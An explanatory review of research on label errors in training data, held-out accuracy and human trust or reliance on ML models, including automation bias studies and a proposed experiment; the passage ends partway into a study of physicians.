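# Human Trust in Accurate Models Trained on Erroneous Data

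## The choice between a good accuracy score and good data

Machine learning models learn from examples, which often contain mistakes. People deciding whether to use a model can therefore consider both its test score and the quality of its training data, but the two sometimes conflict. A person may learn that some of a model's training data were wrong and still prefer that model because its reported accuracy is higher. Whether this preference is a mistake, and how common it is, are open questions. Statisticians, psychologists of automation and people who study data work have each examined part of the problem, but few experiments have given people exactly this choice.

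*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd, 2026) uses records of 870,514 Android apps and a model that predicts which of them will disappear from Google's app store. Users of such a model want to know which apps break the store's rules, but the labels only show which apps disappeared between two checks by an earlier team. Apps that were gone at the second check were labeled "removed", and those still there were labeled "stable". If a hobbyist loses interest and withdraws a harmless game, it gets the same label as a wallpaper app that Google takes down for flooding its users with advertisements. A spam clone that nobody has caught yet is labeled "stable".

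The researchers ran three automatic detectors over the data, threw out apps that looked mislabelled, and trained the model again. With nothing thrown out, the model had an AUC of 0.7927, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen removed app above a randomly chosen stable one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). None of the models trained on cleaned data scored higher. Dropping the apps that all three detectors flagged, 7,598 in the whole collection, lowered the AUC by 0.0003. Dropping everything that one especially liberal detector flagged, about 30% of the collection, lowered it by 0.0232.

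A reviewer going by the score would accept the model trained on uncleaned data. But the test apps were labelled from the same two snapshots of the store, so they contain the same kind of mistake, and a model that had learned the store's rules perfectly would lose points on every mislabelled app. Malware scans give some outside support for suspecting the labels. Among the removals that all three detectors flagged, apps that two malware scanners confirmed as malicious appeared at only 0.43 times the expected rate. Still, nobody knows why any particular app disappeared, so the flagged labels are only suspected errors. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues also think the larger cleaning removed difficult, informative cases that the model needed, and they did not test the differences for significance.

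The case only partly fits the question. AUC is related to accuracy but not the same, programs did the "checking", and no person in the study had to choose between the models. But the case does show that a reviewer would have to find out where the errors got in and whether they also got into the test.

### From raw records to a score

The machine learning pipeline is the series of steps from collecting data to using a model. Somebody collects records, people or programs label them, and somebody cleans them. A program then fits the model to most of the data (training), the developers score it on the rest (testing), and the model goes into use. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) repeats an often-cited estimate that data preparation takes 80% of the time in a project before training starts.

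*A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between what a database entry should represent and what it does represent. It lists 35 types of error and warning sign for tables alone, under the headings missing, incorrect and redundant. Some are hard to notice, such as when a form stores −99 for "unknown" and the missing value looks like an actual one. Others, such as outliers, are only possible signs of a mistake, and someone has to judge whether there is one. A training data error is any such fault in the data a model learns from, whether a wrong label, a wrong value, a duplicate or a missing entry.

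Errors can enter at every step before training. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026) traces them through a database of crystal properties that the researchers' own software compiled from published papers. Some values were already wrong in the papers. Others became wrong when they were read, as when an electric field of "5 kV/cm" was recorded as a temperature of 5 kelvin, or when they were merged, as when a program changed a number's unit without converting the number. A step meant to fix spacing in the text also split the formula for barium titanate into "Ba Ti O", and every later stage used the broken formula.

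That last example is a reason to distinguish data cleaning from data validation. Data cleaning means finding faulty records and repairing, completing or removing them. Data validation means checking whether data are fit for use, and a cleaned dataset needs it as much as a raw one.

Wrong labels are so common that a reviewer who insisted on error-free training data could approve very few datasets. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) puts the rate at roughly 5% of labels in real-world datasets. A 2021 audit by Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, cited by Dobles Montalvan and colleagues, found at least 3.3% on average across ten widely used benchmark datasets.

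Accuracy comes in near the end of the pipeline. The developers run the finished model on cases they kept back from training and count how often its answer matches the recorded label. The share of matches is the held-out accuracy. For m held-out cases, where h(xᵢ) is the model's answer on case i and yᵢ is the recorded label,

held-out accuracy = 1 − (1/m) · Σᵢ 1{h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ}

The term 1{…} equals 1 when the model's answer and the label differ and 0 when they match, so the formula compares answers only with labels, not with the truth. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) therefore uses two names for the expected share of mismatches. It is the model's risk, or real error rate, when the labels are known to be right, and only a "disagreement rate" when they may be faulty.

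A model tested against wrong labels can gain points by reproducing a mistake and lose points for being right. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found both effects when it rescored image classifiers on part of ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that models tend to get wrong. With corrected labels, the accuracy of the best of 103 models rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. The net change was small because 26% of the model's apparent errors were correct answers, while 13% of its apparent successes named things that were not in the picture. The models' ranking changed less than their scores did. Because ImageNet-Hard was built from images that models got wrong, it probably has a higher share of bad labels than ordinary tests, so these percentages should not be applied to those tests.

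An independent clean test set, with labels checked separately from the process that produced the training labels, would settle such doubts. The Google Play researchers had none. They name a hand-corrected test set as the next step and say that no attempt at cleaning can be tested fairly without one.

### Random and systematic error

How much a training data error matters depends heavily on whether it follows a pattern. A random error has no pattern for the model to learn. Manoj and colleagues give the example of software misreading one digit in one paper. If several other papers report the same quantity, the correct values outnumber the wrong one, and comparing them exposes the mistake. A systematic error follows a pattern, so a model can learn and repeat it. Their example is a unit convention that the software misreads the same way in every paper that uses it. The wrong values then match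 one another and may outnumber the right ones. When that happens, comparing values no longer helps, and somebody has to check them against the laws of physics or trace them back to their source.

*MechDetect* (Jung, Chandler and colleagues, 2025) illustrates three error mechanisms with a toy table of heroes and their quests. Entries in the quest column may go missing purely by chance, whenever the hero's name starts with P, or whenever the number of quests is greater than 5. The third mechanism is hard to detect in practice because the values that would reveal it are missing. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) draws a similar distinction between label errors that flip a label to any other class with equal probability and those that favour one particular wrong class.

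A small experiment suggests that the damage from wrong labels depends on the kind of error as well as the number. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) trained a model to sort short messages, such as support tickets, after corrupting some of the training labels and leaving the held-out labels unchanged. Randomly swapping 10% of the training labels changed accuracy by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change. Randomly swapping 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Replacing the same 20% share with the wrong label that models most easily confuse with the right one lowered it by 7.4 points.

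Each of those figures comes from a single run, and a language model wrote all the messages and their labels. The same generator also produced both the training and held-out items, so a mistake it makes consistently would appear in both sets and would not lower the score. Reviewers have the most reason to worry about this case, because a model that learns the shared mistake scores higher on the test.

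The errors in the Google Play labels seem more systematic than random. When Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model on only the 3,021 training apps that all three detectors had flagged, it scored an AUC of 0.2518, far worse than guessing, so the relationship between an app's features and its label was reversed in that group. They treat this as their strongest evidence, but it should carry somewhat less weight because two of the detectors look for apps whose labels clash with their features or their neighbours. A group selected that way would show some reversal even if every label were correct.

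Deliberate corruption, called poisoning, is a different problem because an attacker chooses which examples to alter. Diochnos uses "noise" to mean errors that fall on examples by chance.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion, trust and reliance

Excessive deference to machines is usually called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as users' tendency to "overly rely on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information". The report's glossary defines it more loosely, as relying on a system without sufficient scrutiny. A reviewer who never asks about the training data fits the looser definition, while one who learns of the label errors and dismisses them fits the stricter one, provided the errors are in fact evidence against the model.

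In automation bias, people either act on a system's wrong output or miss a problem because the system failed to flag it. A moderator using the Google Play model might take down a healthy app because the model rated it a likely removal, or leave a spam clone in the store because no warning appeared. Automation bias can also occur earlier in the pipeline. *The Human Factor in Data Cleaning* (2026) describes how people who clean data put too much trust in their tools' flags, suggested repairs and filled-in values.

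Findings about alarms may not apply to choosing between two models. In the standard examples, a person sees one particular output, such as an alarm or a diagnosis, and has some chance to check it. A reviewer comparing models sees a summary score, which is automated output only in a loose sense, since people picked the test and decided what would count as a right answer.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) links it to people regarding the system's advice as inferior. A reviewer who chooses the model with checked data over the higher-scoring one is not averse in this sense, because they still choose an algorithm. An averse reviewer would reject both models and judge the apps by hand, even though either model would have done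 better.

Trust is also distinct from reliance. Lee and See's widely used definition, which *Adjust for Trust* (2025) restates, describes trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as following a model's advice or choosing the model. Studies often measure only one of the two, and *Adjust for Trust* notes that researchers frequently infer trust from reliance.

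That inference can fail. In the interviews and think-aloud sessions behind *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students relied heavily on AI answers they gave little credence, and much less on their teaching staff, whom they trusted. A reviewer could likewise rate a model's training data as poor, say they distrust the model, and choose it anyway. Researchers might then conclude that the warning about the data had worked if they looked only at a questionnaire, and that it had not if they looked only at the choices. Some researchers also ask about training data credibility, or how believable and dependable a user judges the training data to be. That judgment may or may not affect what the user thinks of the model, and it is even less certain to affect what the user does.

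Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. From 729 search results, they kept 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Twenty of those used novices, who may not resemble the people who approve models professionally. Measuring reliance this way also requires knowing which advice was correct, so when the recorded labels are in doubt, someone has to establish the right answers first.

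### Three views of the preference

On one view, a reviewer who prefers the more accurate model despite its faulty data is showing automation bias, discounting the evidence against the model because a machine-produced result looks authoritative.

Others think it is often reasonable to prefer a good accuracy score to good data. Models can tolerate a fair amount of error in their training data, and a test result is more direct evidence of how a model will perform than a list of faults in its data.

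A different explanation lies in the reviewer's organisation. Checking data takes a lot of work, brings little reward and mostly goes unnoticed, so the accuracy figure is often the only evidence anyone has prepared.

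## What people do when they learn that the training data are wrong

No published experiment appears to have asked people to choose between a more accurate model trained on erroneous data and a less accurate one trained on clean data, both before and after they learned about the errors. Existing studies each have part of this design. In some, people see wrong labels and then rate how much they trust the system. In others, they see an accuracy score next to a data quality score, or choose between a model that performs better and one with some other advantage. Studies in which researchers plant faults in a dataset to see whether data scientists notice are less relevant, because they test whether people find errors rather than how they respond to known errors.

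### Wrong labels, then correct answers

In *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed people wrong labels and afterwards asked about trust. Their 430 online participants read about Emotion Reader AI, a fictional system said to recognise facial expressions in social media photographs after training on nearly 10,000 faces labelled by volunteers. Each participant then saw a sample of the faces, labelled "happy" or "sad". The researchers randomly assigned participants to see a sample in which either all the labels were correct or half were wrong. At the end, they told participants that the system did not exist.

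Participants next rated how credible, trustworthy, reliable and dependable the training data were, on a scale from 1 to 7, and Chen and Sundar averaged the four ratings into a measure of training data credibility. After that, about a third of participants saw the system classify four faces, two of Black people and two of White people, and get all four right. Another third saw it get the White faces right and the Black faces wrong. The rest did not see how the system performed. Everyone then filled in a questionnaire about trust.

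People noticed the bad labels. When asked whether the labelling was accurate and free of error, participants who had seen correct labels gave it an average of 6.10, and those who had seen faulty labels gave it 1.77. Credibility ratings were 3.15 points lower with the faulty labels, on a scale that spans six points. By a rough calculation, whether the labels were correct or faulty accounts for about 60% of the variation in the credibility ratings. It made no difference whether participants had watched a crowd worker do some labelling or had labelled a few faces themselves. So when errors are this obvious, a mistaken belief that the training data are fine probably doesn't explain why people still trust the system.

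The results for trust are more complicated. The figures below are for cognitive trust, the belief that a system is competent and reliable, again on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What participants saw of the system's performance | Low credibility | Medium credibility | High credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.37 | 4.87 | 5.62 |
| Four faces, all correct | 4.61 | 5.37 | 5.75 |
| Four faces, both Black faces wrong | 3.53 | 3.62 | 3.66 |

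Four correct answers raised trust by 1.24 points among people who thought little of the data, but by only 0.13 among people who thought well of it. The gap between the groups shrank by about half, from 2.25 points to 1.14, which gives some support to the idea that good performance makes up for bad data in people's minds. Chen and Sundar draw nearly the opposite lesson from the middle row. They point out that poor data can undermine trust even in a system that performs without bias, and they advise designers to advertise credible labels instead of simply promoting accuracy figures.

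Chen and Sundar's questionnaire results on behavioural trust, their term for willingness to follow the system's judgements, point more strongly in that direction. Among participants who had watched a crowd worker do the labelling, correct labels raised this willingness by an estimated 2.32 points when they saw none of the system's answers, by 1.78 points after four correct answers and by 1.39 points after biased ones. These estimates cover only the part of the effect that runs through the credibility rating. The system's performance did not significantly change the size of the effect, so on this measure correct answers did little to offset the bad labels.

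When the system performed poorly, good data no longer increased cognitive trust, as the bottom row of the table shows. This does not establish that people care more about results than about data, for two reasons. First, a system that gets both Black faces wrong also gets half its cases wrong, so the design cannot separate a reaction to bias from a reaction to inaccuracy. Second, the same people's willingness to act still depended on the data. Those who had found the data credible remained more willing to follow a system they had just seen fail on every Black face. Chen and Sundar call this a form of automation bias, though here the excessive trust came from good data rather than a good score.

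Four answers are very little evidence about a system. A model that is right 70% of the time gets four in a row right about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and one that guesses between two expressions does so about 6% of the time. Nobody in the study saw an accuracy figure. If four answers raised trust by more than a point, a held-out accuracy figure based on thousands of cases might raise it more. It might also raise it less, because people may find four faces they can check themselves more convincing than a percentage.

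The label errors were extreme, too. When half of the happy faces are labeled "sad" and half of the sad faces are labeled "happy", a system that learned only from those labels could not tell the two apart. A participant who then saw four correct answers might sensibly have concluded that the sample of labels was unrepresentative. Real datasets have far fewer errors, perhaps 5%, and Chen and Sundar leave open how people would react to labels that are 90% correct.

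Finally, participants only answered a questionnaire about one system. They had no other system to choose and nothing to lose if their trust was misplaced. They also learned about the data before the performance, whereas a reviewer usually sees the score first and may have already formed an opinion before learning of the errors.

### An accuracy score next to a data quality score

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?*, measured people's choices. Their 330 participants each judged 30 cases: ten images of skin that might show cancer, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews that might be fake. For each case, participants could answer themselves or leave the decision to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they then learned whether the answer was right. They were paid a fixed £2.50 plus £0.10 for each correct answer.

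Some of the systems were right 90% of the time. The others, which the researchers call lemons after the economists' term for a product with hidden defects, were right only 15% of the time. Each system had an accuracy score, as if from a test, and a data quality score, which represented how well its training data had prepared it for new cases. Every lemon had a low data quality score. But a third of the lemons had accuracy scores of around 90%, as high as the good systems, and the rest scored around 65%. The high-scoring lemons resemble the models this report is about, because they test well but have bad training data.

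Six groups of 50 people saw either just the systems' names or the names with accuracy scores, and chose from a pool with three, six or nine lemons. A seventh group of 30 people saw both the accuracy score and the data quality score, and always chose from a pool with nine lemons. The researchers kept this group small because they thought the right choice would be obvious.

How much the accuracy score is worth by itself depends on how common the lemons are. If λ is the share of lemons in the pool, the chance that a system with a high accuracy score is a good one is

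(1 − λ) / ((1 − λ) + λ/3)

That comes to about 88% with three lemons in the pool, 67% with six and 25% with nine. Someone who always picked a high-scoring system from the pool with nine lemons would get about 34% of cases right, below the 55% that Erlei and colleagues expected people to get right unaided.

Seeing the accuracy scores did not change how often people handed over a decision, but it changed which system they picked. With three lemons in the pool, the scores cut the odds of picking a lemon by about 90%. With nine lemons, the odds fell by only a little over half, and people did not earn significantly more than those who saw only names. Showing the data quality score in the nine-lemon pool cut the odds of picking a lemon to less than 1% of what they were with names alone, and people got about three more answers right in every ten.

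People who could see that a high-scoring system had bad data almost never picked it. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that a good accuracy score blinds people to data quality, but it is limited because participants gave up no accuracy by rejecting those systems. The only system in the pool with good data always had an equally high accuracy score. A participant who looked only at data quality would therefore have made the same choice as one who weighed both scores carefully, so the results cannot show how much weight either score carried.

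The study also made data quality unusually easy to act on. A tutorial explained the term, only people who passed a comprehension test took part, and participants would soon have learned from the feedback after each case that systems with bad data fail, which was always true in the simulation. With real models, some training data errors do little harm, and a reviewer seldom sees thirty outcomes before deciding.

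The same 30 people handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, even though they could see which system was right 90% of the time. This result is harder to reconcile with excessive trust in machines. On average, they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they would have by using the good system throughout. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people were overconfident, wanted to keep control or still distrusted AI for other reasons. Whatever the reason, this looks more like algorithm aversion than automation bias, and an experiment that only lets people choose between two models would miss those who want neither.

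### What an accuracy figure does by itself

There is better evidence on how an accuracy figure affects people who know nothing about the training data. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their answer. One group got no accuracy figure. Each of the others read that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large set of earlier cases. All groups saw the same predictions, so any difference in how often they followed the model came from the figure.

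People followed the model more often when they had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate than when they had read a lower figure or none. The effect was fairly small, with the stated accuracy explaining about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer after disagreeing with it. After 20 cases, the researchers told everyone that the model had been right on 80% of them, and for the next 20 cases the originally stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation. Paying some participants an extra $0.10 for each correct answer made no detectable difference in either set of 20 cases.

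Two further experiments varied how accurate the model was on the cases people saw. When it got only 55% of the first 20 cases right, people who had read that it was 90% accurate no longer followed it detectably more than people who had read that it was 60% accurate. But when Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 90% and 50% in a new sample of 1,042 people, the stated accuracy still had an effect, even after the model had performed that poorly. An exploratory analysis suggested that people mostly compared the model's results with their own and trusted it more if it had done better than they had.

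People therefore do trust a stated accuracy less when the model's performance contradicts it, though they may not abandon it altogether. Learning that the labels were wrong would also give them a reason to doubt the stated accuracy but, unlike seeing the model get 55% of cases right, would not give them another figure to use instead, so they may still rely on the original. Yin and colleagues did not test this, since their participants learned nothing about how the model was trained.

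Information about training data does not always make people more careful, either. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicts that Black men will fail the American bar exam and everyone else will pass. Because most candidates pass, the model is 93.7% accurate. Predicting that every candidate passes would be 94.8% accurate, but the 83 participants had no way of knowing that.

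All participants saw eight candidates' profiles with the model's predictions. The first group saw nothing else, the second also saw accuracy statistics, and the third saw those statistics plus charts of the training data and short profiles of similar past candidates with their actual results. All the information was true, but none of it helped anyone judge whether the model was fair. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Its trust scores were also higher than the first group's (25.3 against 16.8). The second group's score, 20.1, did not differ significantly from either.

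These comparisons are rough because each group had fewer than 30 people. Still, the extra agreement appeared only when participants also saw details of the training data, even though those details gave no reason for it. A long description of a dataset might reassure a reviewer because it is long. However, the participants never learned that anything was wrong, and the model's fault was in its rule, not its labels.

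*Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) found a similar pattern when 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and identified similar-looking animals with a model's help. Each of four types of information about the system increased participants' trust in its recommendations. Participants also trusted wrong recommendations on tasks they usually got right themselves. Neither knowing a lot about machine learning nor being told that the system had low confidence in its answer prevented this.

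Chen and Sundar report that Anik and Bunt (2021) found that showing people the demographics of training data can help them identify bias in a system. But in an earlier study, Chen and Sundar found that people who looked at the labelled images could not tell racially balanced training data from imbalanced data, and rated both as equally biased. Both results would make sense if people react to a fault when someone has summed it up for them but miss it when they have to work it out themselves. The bad labels in the 2023 experiment may have had such a large effect because people could see immediately that a smiling face labelled "sad" was wrong.

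### Choosing between models with different strengths

A few studies have made people choose between models when none was best in every respect. Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward (2018), in *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two options whose features vary at random. Researchers then estimate from many such choices how much each feature affects people's decisions. The options were algorithms for predicting whether offenders would commit another crime. According to Yin and colleagues, people generally paid most attention to the size of the training data, the source of the algorithm and its stated accuracy, and less often considered how relevant the training data were.

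This comes close to the missing experiment, because people could weigh a model's accuracy against a feature of its data. But that feature was relevance, and even records of the right offenders in the right state can list the wrong outcomes. People might consider wrong records a more serious problem than irrelevant ones.

*Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation* (2019) reports a survey experiment in which people consistently preferred algorithms that used larger datasets when the descriptions left out accuracy. Cleaning often makes a dataset smaller, as it did in the Google Play study. If people take size as a sign of quality, they could prefer the model trained on uncleaned data for both its data and its score, without weighing one against the other.

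Gaba, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?*, tested a different trade-off on 1,326 people. In each of 48 rounds, participants chose between an investment model that gave men and women the same return and one that gave a higher average return but favoured one gender. For example, the fair model might return 50% to everybody, while the other returned 40% to men and 80% to women, an average of 60%. Participants read in the instructions that more accurate models earned more, so the average return stood in for accuracy.

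Men chose the fair model about 36% of the time and women about 49%, so people more often chose the biased model, which performed better, even though its bias was visible. Self-interest explains part of this. When people invested for themselves and the biased model favoured their own gender, men chose the fair model only 17% of the time and women 26%. When the biased model disadvantaged their own gender, the figures rose to 50% and 69%.

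People who scored higher on a short test of quantitative reasoning chose the fair model less often, so a preference for performance need not come from carelessness. In a later experiment, people avoided a model labeled "biased" even when it was the fairer of the two. This suggests that a notice about errors in the training labels could also deter people from using a model that those errors had barely affected.

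The format of the information also mattered, though not consistently. In the main experiment, people chose the fair model in 50% of cases when they read the returns as text and in 35% when they saw a bar chart. In a follow-up with 410 people and more varieties of text and chart, the difference nearly vanished and slightly reversed (41% for text and 43% for charts). Any experiment on data errors would have to describe the errors in more than one way to rule out the possibility that its results came from a particular format.

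The main difference from the question about data errors is the kind of flaw. An investor who accepts a biased model still gets the return shown on the screen, because bias does not make the figures false. Label errors, however, can make the accuracy figure itself wrong. Someone might therefore willingly accept unfairness for a higher return but refuse a model whose return was in doubt.

*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) gave 468 people the role of deciding which system an organisation would use. Of these studies, this one comes closest to the reviewer's job. Participants chose among three systems for medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. One was 75% accurate and fully transparent, another 85% accurate and partly transparent, and the third 95% accurate and not transparent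 at all.

When choices were coded from 1 for the most transparent system to 3 for the most accurate, the average was 1.99, almost exactly in the middle. Many people were therefore willing to give up ten or twenty points of accuracy to understand how a system reached its decisions. The odds of preferring accuracy were nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring. Whether the descriptions gave an accuracy rate or an error rate made no significant difference. Telling some participants that they would have to justify their decision seemed to push them towards accuracy, but the effect depended on which inattentive participants the researchers excluded, so they did not interpret it.

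These were one-off choices in imagined situations, where giving up accuracy had no real consequences. People may also want transparency whatever its effect on accuracy, because it lets them explain a decision to a patient or an applicant. Clean training data don't help with that and matter to a reviewer mostly for what they imply about the model's future performance, so people might give up less accuracy for them.

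### An experiment that would answer the question

Researchers could start with the design of Hunsicker and colleagues, replacing transparency with clean data. They would also need to know which model is better, to tell a mistaken preference from a sound one. They could take a task with carefully checked labels, introduce errors into a copy of the training labels, and train one model on the faulty copy and another on the clean original.

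In each pair, the model trained on faulty labels has to score higher than the other model. In half of the pairs, the researchers could give it more examples or a better learning method, so that it really is more accurate despite the errors. In the other half, they could put the same systematic error into the test labels, so that it scores higher only because it repeats the error. A participant who always chooses the model with the higher score would then choose well in the first half and badly in the second.

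Each participant would first see two accuracy figures and choose a model. They would then receive some further information and choose again, with the option of rejecting both models and doing the task themselves. Six groups would cover the main possibilities:

- A control group would learn a harmless fact about the data, such as when the records were collected. Correll and colleagues' results suggest that even irrelevant details can change people's opinion of a model, so a group that learned nothing would be a poor comparison.
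- A second group would learn that some of the training labels were wrong, and nothing about the test.
- A third group would learn the same, and also that somebody had checked the test labels independently.
- A fourth group would learn that the test labels came from the same faulty process as the training labels.
- A fifth group would receive the same information as the second but could have the test labels checked, at the price of a few minutes' work.
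- A sixth group would choose between two human inspectors with different test scores, the better of whom had learned the job from a faulty manual.

The comparison between the third and fourth groups matters most. Both know that the training data contain errors, but only the fourth has a strong reason to doubt the accuracy score. People who weigh the evidence sensibly should mostly stay with the higher-scoring model in the third group and reject it much more often in the fourth. People who defer to the score would behave the same way in both. The fifth group would show whether people rely on the score because they prefer it or because they have nothing else to go on. The sixth would show whether this deference is specific to machines, since people may trust a human's test score just as much.

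The main measure should be the second choice, and it should have consequences. For example, the chosen model could answer 20 new cases, and participants could earn a payment for each answer that agrees with the checked labels. Questions about trust and training data credibility should come after that choice, because asking about credibility strongly hints that the data matter. A short check should also test whether participants understood what was wrong with the labels.

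Further pairs could vary the gap between the scores, from 2 to 15 points for example, and the share of wrong labels, from a realistic 5% to the 50% that Chen and Sundar used. This would measure how many points of accuracy people will give up for clean data. The main result would still have to come from the first pair, because anyone who has learned about bad labels once will look for them in every later pair.

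As for the sample, suppose that 60% of one group and 50% of another choose the higher-scoring model. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384 people

Six groups would require roughly 2,300 people, not many more than Yin and colleagues recruited for their first experiment. In Erlei and colleagues' study, 30 people saw both scores. If each of 30 people makes one choice, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way.

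Online volunteers would be enough for most of this experiment, but the question is also about people who approve models for a living, and they are harder to recruit. With 100 of them in each of the third and fourth groups, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. That might be enough, since anyone who understands how a held-out test works should react strongly to learning that the test's labels are wrong.

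## The view that the preference is automation bias

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have often seen people follow an automated system when they had good reason not to. On this view, a reviewer who still prefers the higher-scoring model after learning about its bad training labels is doing the same thing. If so, telling reviewers about data errors won't change many decisions, because they will discount the errors.

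### How a score could outweigh evidence about the data

Suppose an insurer is comparing two models that detect fraudulent claims. One is 94% accurate and the other 91%, but an audit has found that 6% of the first model's training labels are wrong. The accuracies are easy to compare, but working out what the label errors mean is much harder, because the insurer would need to know whether the errors follow a pattern, whether the model has learned it, and whether the test labels contain the same errors.

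On the automation bias view, people prefer the accurate model because it is tempting to go by the score alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, quote an established description of automation bias, in which people use a system's recommendations as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", a shortcut that saves them the work of checking.

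An experiment with charts rather than scores gives some support to this idea. In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 people with machine learning experience to explore and answer questions about data on the Titanic's passengers and a model that predicted who survived. Some had only ordinary tools, while others also had charts of how each passenger's details affected the model's predictions. People with static charts spent about a fifth as long on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. Interactive charts, which the researchers had hoped would encourage closer thought, did not help either. The researchers conclude that people settled for an understanding that seemed good enough. An accuracy figure is even easier to take in than a chart, so it might have the same effect, but nobody in the experiment had to choose a model.

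People may also assume the machine is competent. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A high test score could likewise make checking seem unnecessary, although reading that a model is accurate may affect people less than working with it.

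Finally, a reviewer who already favours a model can explain away its bad labels. They might decide that the errors are random and will cancel out, or that any serious problem would have lowered the test score. These excuses are hard to recognise because both are sometimes true.

### Data scientists who explained faults away

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with 1994 US census data that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Each participant got the data, a model trained to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two interpretability tools, which draw charts of how features such as age or education affect the predictions. The researchers then asked about each damaged feature.

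| Fault | How it appeared in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled-in values | An age of 38, the average, for 10% of the people earning over $50,000 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" as separate kinds of employer | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features recording the same level of education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours grouped into 0–30, 30–60, 60–90 and over 90 | 3 of 11 |

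Participants caught the faults 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any request for more testing, as a catch. They did better when asked about a problem directly. When the researchers asked whether a model trained on 1994 data would work well today, 10 of the 11 participants expressed doubts.

The false ages are the most relevant of the four faults here. Only high earners received them, so the model learned to treat being 38 as a sign of a high income, and the age chart had a spike at 38. The models were about 90% accurate on test data. If the test data contained the same false ages, they would have raised that score by helping the model identify high earners.

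Some participants saw the spike and accepted it. One said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical test on the ages, found that it agreed with the chart and concluded, "All's good!" But the test used the same faulty data as the chart, so the two were bound to agree. The same participant reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Two others, by contrast, made little use of the tool because they found its charts unclear.

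Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, yet they rated it about as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated its readiness above the midpoint of the scale. In one chart, widowed people seemed to earn more, which one respondent justified by suggesting that they were more likely to inherit assets.

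The automation bias view predicts this pattern, in which people doubt a model and approve it anyway. But most participants in the first study never noticed the faults, so they weren't knowingly discounting them. Survey respondents had no model trained on clean data to choose instead, and their ratings had no consequences. It's also unclear how much the accuracy figure influenced them. One respondent would have deployed the model because its performance numbers looked good, while another called it "far away from deployment" partly because there was no overall test score.

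Experience seemed to help somewhat. People who had used machine learning for longer gave lower readiness ratings, as did those who read the charts more accurately. But one respondent with only two months' experience worried about the spike in the age chart, and another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in charts that the researchers had scrambled.

More caution does not always lead to better answers, though. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) gave a similar task to 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists. The novices let the charts guide them, while the experts used the charts selectively to test their own ideas. The novices answered 80.9% of questions about the data and model correctly, against 74.2% for the experts. With so few people, that difference could easily be chance, but it gives no sign that the experts' caution improved their answers.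 The questions mostly tested interpretation of the model's output, which may have favoured those who had studied every chart.

### Physicians whose patients contradicted the AI

In Kaur and colleagues' studies, people had to find the evidence against the model themselves, but *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) showed it to participants directly. Its two online experiments involved 105 and 118 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one a drug whose effectiveness was still unproven. An AI system had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician saw the AI's label before each decision and learned afterwards whether the patient recovered.

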